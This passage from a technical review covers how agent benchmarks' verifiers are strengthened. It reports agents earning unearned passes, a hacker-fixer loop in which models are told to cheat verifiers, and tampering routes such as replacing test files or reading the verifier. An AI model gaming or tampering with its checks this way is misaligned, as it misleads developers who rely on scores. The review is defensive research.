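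where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With pₒ = 0.87 and κ = 0.25, chance alone would already produce agreement of about 83%. This happens when nearly all the runs fall into one category.

The published figures imply that unearned passes were the dominant category. With three labels instead of two, the researchers agreed in 31 cases and kappa rose to 0.54. That is possible only if the dominant category is the one the third label splits, and it splits the unearned passes. Because one researcher was consistently harsher than the other, the two-label counts work out to 33 runs that both called unearned, one that both called legitimate, and five on which they disagreed.

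The judges matched the researchers on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed on one of the three labels. But at most one of those runs was legitimate, so the test shows almost nothing about how often the judges wrongly accuse an honest agent. It also provides little evidence about how many unearned passes they miss among ordinary runs, most of which they consider legitimate. The test provides somewhat better support for the split between violations and other unearned passes, though 39 runs is still a small sample.

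### What code and passing runs reveal

Reading passing runs can uncover problems outside the verifier's code. In one *Agents' Last Exam* task, the agent had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot from the shapes of its parts. Three models found an existing description online and used it. The verifier correctly accepted a good description, and reading its code would not have revealed that the answer could be downloaded. Passing runs also show how often agents exploit a defect, which matters when a developer has time to fix only a few of many suspected defects.

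Passing runs reveal only the holes that some agent has already used. On 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 both passed, only Fable 5 committed a violation on 25 tasks, and only Opus 4.7 did on one. A reviewer who had read every passing run by Opus 4.7 would have missed all 25. Reading the code can reveal a hole before any agent finds it.

Code review can also uncover false rejections, which never appear among the passing runs. On MCP-Atlas, Luo and colleagues found a low rate of unearned passes, while Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that the benchmark's judge rejected many correct paraphrases. These findings are compatible, but a developer who read only the passing runs would conclude that the judge works well.

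## How checks are strengthened without rejecting correct work

A condition added to reject wrong outcomes can also reject correct ones. Anyone who tightens a check therefore has to look for correct attempts that the new condition would reject, as well as for the wrong outcome it is meant to catch.

### General design rules

When the stored data and the agent's account disagree, a verifier should rely on the data, because the account is easier to fake. Zhang and colleagues added this rule to Veritas, a system in which a language model writes verifiers, after they saw verifiers accept attempts whose conversation contradicted the database. A Veritas verifier consults the trajectory only for what the state can't show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before a refund. If no evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier leaves it unchecked instead of inventing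 a substitute check. In the file-shredding task, for example, a check that searched for one particular command would reject an agent that overwrote the files with another tool.

A verifier should also read an application's own data rather than its screen, because a serious mistake can look tiny in a screenshot. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 desktop programs, and its verifiers read sources such as a browser's debugging interface, settings databases and saved files. On 120 attempts that people had also judged, the verifiers agreed with the human judgment on 113, and a model judge agreed with it on 95.

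Much of the verifiers' lead over the model judge came from repairs. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy practice tasks, compared the verifiers' verdicts with a model's, and traced 76 disagreements to faults in the verifiers. A model fixed 68 of them. The repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with people from 85% to 94%, compared with 79% for the judge. Some requirements are hard to check from data alone. For example, a drawing program's file may not show whether an arrow visibly connects two boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks with such requirements out of the benchmark.

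Many programs show a change on the screen before they save or apply it. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a committed result. In one task, a page shows three similar tables of orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click that table's Apply button. An agent that selects the right filters without applying them fails, and so does one that also filters the orders. Each task's specification lists wrong outcomes like these that must fail, and they can also be used as near-misses to test the verifier. A check should require a separate commit step only where the interface has one. Some controls take effect at once, and a verifier that required a click on Save would reject every correct attempt.

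The test cases should include some that the starting state fails, since otherwise an agent can earn credit for changing nothing. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) applies this rule to long coding tasks in which each step starts from the agent's own earlier code. For example, when the agent upgrades an interpreter for the programming language Lua to a new version, its old code fails the tests of the new requirements. Most of the verifiers also retest older behavior to protect the frame condition, but the starting code should already pass those tests, so they can't show that the agent has done anything.

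Each of these rules can lead someone writing a check to demand more than the task instruction requires. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, recommend that a verifier check exactly what the task statement declares, enforcing every stated constraint and accepting every solution that satisfies them all.

### The invoice check, rebuilt

The repaired invoice verifier still calculates its expected answer from files the agent can change, accepts empty files in the archive and doesn't check the other 33 invoices. In a stronger version, a program copies the whole folder to a place the agent can't reach before the agent starts. The author can then add the conditions below one at a time.

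| Condition | Wrong outcome it removes | Correct attempt that a careless version rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The expected ids and total come from the stored copy | All 40 invoices deleted, with an empty report and a total of zero | One that finished before midnight, if the verifier runs the next day and uses that day's date |
| The report lists each expected id once and no others | A report that lists all 40 ids | One with a header row, or with the ids in another order |
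| The total equals 18,450 | The right ids without a total | One that writes $18,450.00 |
| The archive holds exactly seven files, with the contents of the originals | Seven empty files with the right names | One that sorts the files into a subfolder for each month |
| The seven originals are gone from the folder | Copies in the archive, with the originals left in place | Hardly any |
| The other 33 invoices are where they were, with the same contents | The other invoices deleted | One that merely opened them, if the verifier compares access times |
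| Nothing else on the disk has changed | An unrelated spreadsheet deleted | One that left a temporary script behind |

The first condition has to be checked before the others because the later comparisons depend on it. The program should also store the date the attempt began. Otherwise an invoice exactly 30 days overdue could cross the limit overnight, and the verifier would require eight ids instead of seven.

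For most of the remaining conditions, the verifier can avoid false rejections by comparing what matters to the user. It can parse the report as a table and normalize the total. It can look for the archived invoices by content, including in subfolders, and ignore access times. It is less clear whether an agent may rename a file while archiving it, since the instruction says to change nothing else. It would be better to specify this in the instruction than only in the verifier.

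The last condition is the hardest to check correctly. Almost any command leaves a trace in a log or a temporary folder, so comparing the whole disk before and after would reject nearly every attempt. The verifier therefore has to exclude some locations, and it misses any damage that occurs only there. Benchmarks that compare whole databases similarly ignore certain fields. Specifying in the instruction whether temporary files may stay could help here too.

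The new version drops the check on the script's exit status, one of the five naive checks. The instruction doesn't require a script, and an agent can do the whole job without one. An agent might also complete the work with a script that crashes while printing its final message. The exit-status check would reject these correct attempts without catching any wrong outcome that the other checks miss.

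A verifier with many conditions can reject many correct attempts even if each condition rarely does. If each of seven conditions wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts, and these errors are independent, the verifier rejects 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, of them. Hard ERP-Bench tasks average 123 conditions, so under the same assumption a verifier with that many would reject about 12% of correct attempts even if each condition wrongly rejected only 0.1%.

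The rebuilt verifier still has false positives. For example, an agent could do everything correctly and then email one of the late customers, which leaves no trace in the files the verifier compares. But this saves the agent no work, because it still has to complete the task. The success predicate is no longer weak by the definition used here, because the easiest false positive takes about as much effort as the easiest correct outcome.

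### How a hacker-fixer loop works

Rebuilding every verifier by hand would take too long for a collection of thousands of tasks. Zhong and colleagues proposed an automatic method in June 2026, the hacker-fixer loop, in which one language model attacks a verifier and another repairs it. In October, Zeng and colleagues (not the team behind Multi-step SWE) published a version with more safeguards, which works as follows:

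1. Isolate the verifier. A program runs the reference solution, notes which files it changes, and draws up a list of outputs. From then on, the verifier runs in a separate environment and receives only the files on the list.
2. Search for an undeserved pass. The hacker, a model with the verifier's code in front of it, tries to get full reward without doing the task. A judge then reads any attempt that passes, in case the hacker solved the task after all.
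3. Patch the hole. The fixer sees the successful attack and some legitimate solutions, and changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of outputs.
4. Review the patch. Another model rejects patches that remove real checks or change what the task requires.
5. Replay known good solutions. The patched verifier has to accept all of them.
6. Solve the task afresh. A model that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution attempts the original instruction, and its solution has to pass.

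If a patch fails one of the last three steps, the fixer gets the reason and tries again. If it passes, the hacker attacks the patched verifier next. The loop ends when the hacker finds no more holes within its budget or when the rounds run out.

Repeated attacks matter because a patch can leave another hole open or create a new one. Zeng and colleagues compared the full loop of attacks and repairs with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance, using the same safeguards. When Claude Opus 5 could read the verifier, it cheated successfully in 83.3% of its attempts after the single repair and 63.1% after the full loop.

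The replay and the fresh solution catch different mistakes. In one task, a patched verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the patch had dropped a file from the list of outputs. A new solution, written differently, needed that file and failed. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the new checks.

To save time, Zhong and colleagues tested patches on KernelBench, a set of tasks about fast programs for graphics processors, against only the reference solution. The fixer blocked the standard way of submitting such a program, which the instructions demonstrate. The reference solution didn't use that method, so it kept passing. On the task they studied in detail, the final verifier stopped every attack in their test set but also rejected every legitimate solution. They then showed the fixer some of these rejected solutions and had it relax two of the defenses. The verifier again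 accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate solutions and still stopped every attack.

### Terminal-Bench before and after hardening

Both teams tested the loop on Terminal-Bench, using 77 tasks in June and 102 in October. They used weaker models inside the loop and stronger ones for the final test, to see whether the repairs still work against more capable agents. The attackers were told to cheat but got no hints about known exploits. The table gives shares of attempts before and after hardening.

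| | June, Gemini 3.1 Pro | October, Gemini 3.1 Pro | October, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, verifier hidden | 39.2% → 16.7% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, verifier readable | – | 83.3% → 40.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Legitimate attempts that pass | 76.1% → 65.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |

Hardening more than halved the success rate of attacks in all three cases when the verifier was hidden. The starting rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ partly because the tasks differ. The June figures also include the attackers' legitimate solutions, which the October figures exclude.

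Patching the tasks lowered the legitimate pass rate by about 11 percentage points in the June version and by about two in the October version. The added safeguards are a likely reason for the improvement, since the June loop had a model solve the patched task once but didn't replay a collection of older solutions. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the review, the replay and the fresh solution together, Opus 5's legitimate pass rate fell to 71.2%. Switching off only the replay lowered it to 87.6%, and switching off either of the others alone made almost no difference, so the three safeguards seem to overlap. The fixer was also a different model in October, which may account for some of the improvement.

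Some of the June loss may come from correctly rejecting flawed work. Both teams count an attempt as legitimate if the agent wasn't told to cheat and the original verifier passed it, but an honest agent can still make a mistake that only the patched verifier catches. But Zhong and colleagues also describe false rejections. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking the result, but it also failed agents that had changed the calculation for a good reason.

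In the table, an agent that can read a hardened verifier still passes without doing the task in 63.1% of attempts. Agents usually can't read the verifier during an attempt, so the 12.1% rate is closer to ordinary use. But a benchmark's verifiers may be public, and a model in training can learn about a hidden verifier by seeing which of its many attempts pass.

Hardening worked less well on the automatically generated SETA tasks. It lowered Opus 5's success from 90.1% to 35.1% with the verifier hidden and from 98.9% to 74.2% with it readable, while legitimate passes fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Zeng and colleagues also left out 86 of the 241 initial SETA tasks because the reference solution no longer passed after isolation or the model in the loop couldn't solve the task. A developer with a similar collection would have to repair such tasks another way or discard them.

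### What isolation fixes

Isolation stops an agent from altering the verifier, its tools or the place where the score is stored. If the verifier brings its own copy of a program such as xrandr, a fake version on the agent's machine can't affect the verdict. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of isolation before making any other repairs. The table shows Opus 5's success with hints about publicly known exploits, with no help, and with read access to the verifier.

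| | Known exploits | No help | Verifier readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Isolation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Repairs without isolation | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Isolation and repairs | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Isolating the verifier in a separate environment blocks most of the known exploits but does little to stop an agent that can read the verifier. It also can't fix a weak check, because it protects the verifier without changing what the verifier tests. The script that diagnosed disks from their file names, for example, would still pass.

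Some of the remaining 96.1% comes from the first list of outputs rather than from weak predicates. The list is deliberately broad so that legitimate solutions survive the move, but this also lets an agent include altered test files with its real work. In one task, the whole project folder was moved, including tests the agent had replaced, until the fixer cut the list down to the one file the agent was supposed to change. When the fixer wasn't allowed to edit the list, Opus 5 with a readable verifier still succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after hardening.

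Repairs and isolation each achieve little alone against an agent that can read the verifier. The agent's success falls by about three points with isolation alone and seven with repairs alone, but by 36 with both, probably because an attacker needs only one weakness to exploit. A better predicate makes little difference if the agent can still tamper with the verifier, as does isolation if the predicate is still weak.

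Isolating the verifier can cause false rejections, because it can check only what was copied. A running server or an open browser session isn't copied with the files, so the verifier has to restart it, and a correct setup may behave differently in the new environment. The OpenComputer verifiers avoid this problem by running in the same environment as the agent, where they can query the live application. However, an agent with command-line access might be able to interfere with them.

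### Correct attempts that verifiers fail

The main drawback of stronger checks is that they can reject correct work, and existing benchmarks already reject some. Dong and colleagues took 150 published attempts that verifiers had marked as failed and looked for ones that should have passed. Two language models labeled all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed.

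| Benchmark | Failed attempts | Correct work rejected | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Of the 150 fail verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10% to 22%). Most of these were false rejections. The rest were on tasks that no agent could have completed. For example, one OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery information, and some AssistantBench tasks needed websites that no longer worked or blocked automated visitors.

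The labels are uncertain, since the share of wrong verdicts on the 104 reviewed attempts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on which model or group of people did the labeling. Without screenshots, one model found eight false rejections instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. A developer who stores only the agent's text and actions will therefore underestimate how strict a verifier is.

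The 16 false rejections are 10.7% of the fails, but the share of correct attempts that a verifier rejects also depends on how many attempts pass. At the same error rate among fails, that share is much higher on a hard benchmark, where fewer attempts pass. Suppose a verifier passes 50 of 100 attempts, all of them correctly, and 10.7% of the other 50 are also correct. It has accepted about 50 of 55 correct attempts. If it passes only ten, the same 10.7% means about ten false rejections among the 90 fails, so it has rejected about half of the correct attempts.

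Gan and colleagues found a similar rate in their review of WebArena-Lite, where 47 of 468 failed runs (10%) were false rejections. Dong and colleagues' rate for WebArena is twice as high, but it is based on only five cases.

WorkArena's verifiers rejected no correct work in this sample. They also accepted an unrequested form field in all 36 of Abrich's pairs, and a verifier that enforces fewer conditions has fewer opportunities to reject correct work. The sample had only 24 attempts, so the true share of fails that were wrong could still be as high as 14%. Dong and colleagues sampled only fails, so their audit can't measure how many false positives each benchmark accepts.

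### Verifiers written by language models

Language models can write verifiers far faster than people, but the verifiers tend to be too strict. In Yin and colleagues' study, verifiers written by 19 models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones.

To rank the models, Yin and colleagues combine the true-positive rate (TPR) with the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid solutions that the verifier rejects. They average both rates over tasks and express them in percent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and the normalized version rescales it:

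normalized balanced accuracy = 2 × (TPR + TNR) / 2 − 100 = TPR + TNR − 100.

The score is the percentage of valid solutions a verifier accepts plus the percentage of invalid ones it rejects, minus 100. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Kimi K3 accepted the most valid solutions (70.2%) and rejected 83.2% of invalid ones, so it scored 53.4. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rejected 95.4% of invalid solutions but accepted only 27.4% of valid ones, so it scored 22.8. GPT-6-astra had the highest score, 62.1.

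The TNR is 100 minus the false-positive rate (FPR), so the score equals the TPR minus the FPR. The same difference matters in Rad and colleagues' analysis of training with random errors. But a verifier with a high score can still consistently accept a particular kind of incorrect work.

The high rejection rates overstate how well the verifiers check solutions, because many verifiers reject everything. In a separate batch written by GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers failed every solution they received, depending on the settings. About a third of the tasks therefore had a perfect rejection rate without any real checking. Verifiers that reject everything also account for 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models.

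A single correct solution is enough to expose a verifier that rejects everything. The models often had no correct solution to test, or submitted the verifier without one that passed. This happened with eight of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined closely, and each time the model reported it in its closing message. One of these verifiers allowed only listed tools in a banking task, and the list omitted a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. Giving GPT-6-astra more time to reason barely changed its overall score, but on tasks that required running code, it became more likely to use up its limited test runs, sometimes before it had written a verifier.

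Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a check back to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. They also recommend that the model test each condition against a solution that differs in a way the task permits. They haven't measured how much this helps.

Veritas, whose developers include three of the VerifierBench authors, tries to prevent such errors by giving the model an exact description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules that the instruction may leave out, and nine short principles. One principle is to judge results rather than implementation details. Another is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from wrong ones.

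Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other agent programs that received no such guidance, all running on the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa and counted a missing verdict as an error.

| Benchmark | Best of the seven others | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
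| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas comes first on all four benchmarks, but by modest margins, and its lead depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex did better on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two. The official verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The researchers removed the faults they knew about, but where an official verifier is still too lenient, a stricter and better one loses points for disagreeing with it.

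Without the principles, the score on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same agent program scored with no guidance. The model used the extra information to write more checks, and those checks rejected more correct attempts.

Even with the principles, Veritas is too strict on difficult tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A developer with a reference solution can find these failures by checking whether the verifier accepts it. Veritas works without one because Zhang and colleagues designed it for tasks from real use, which usually come with neither a verifier nor a worked solution.
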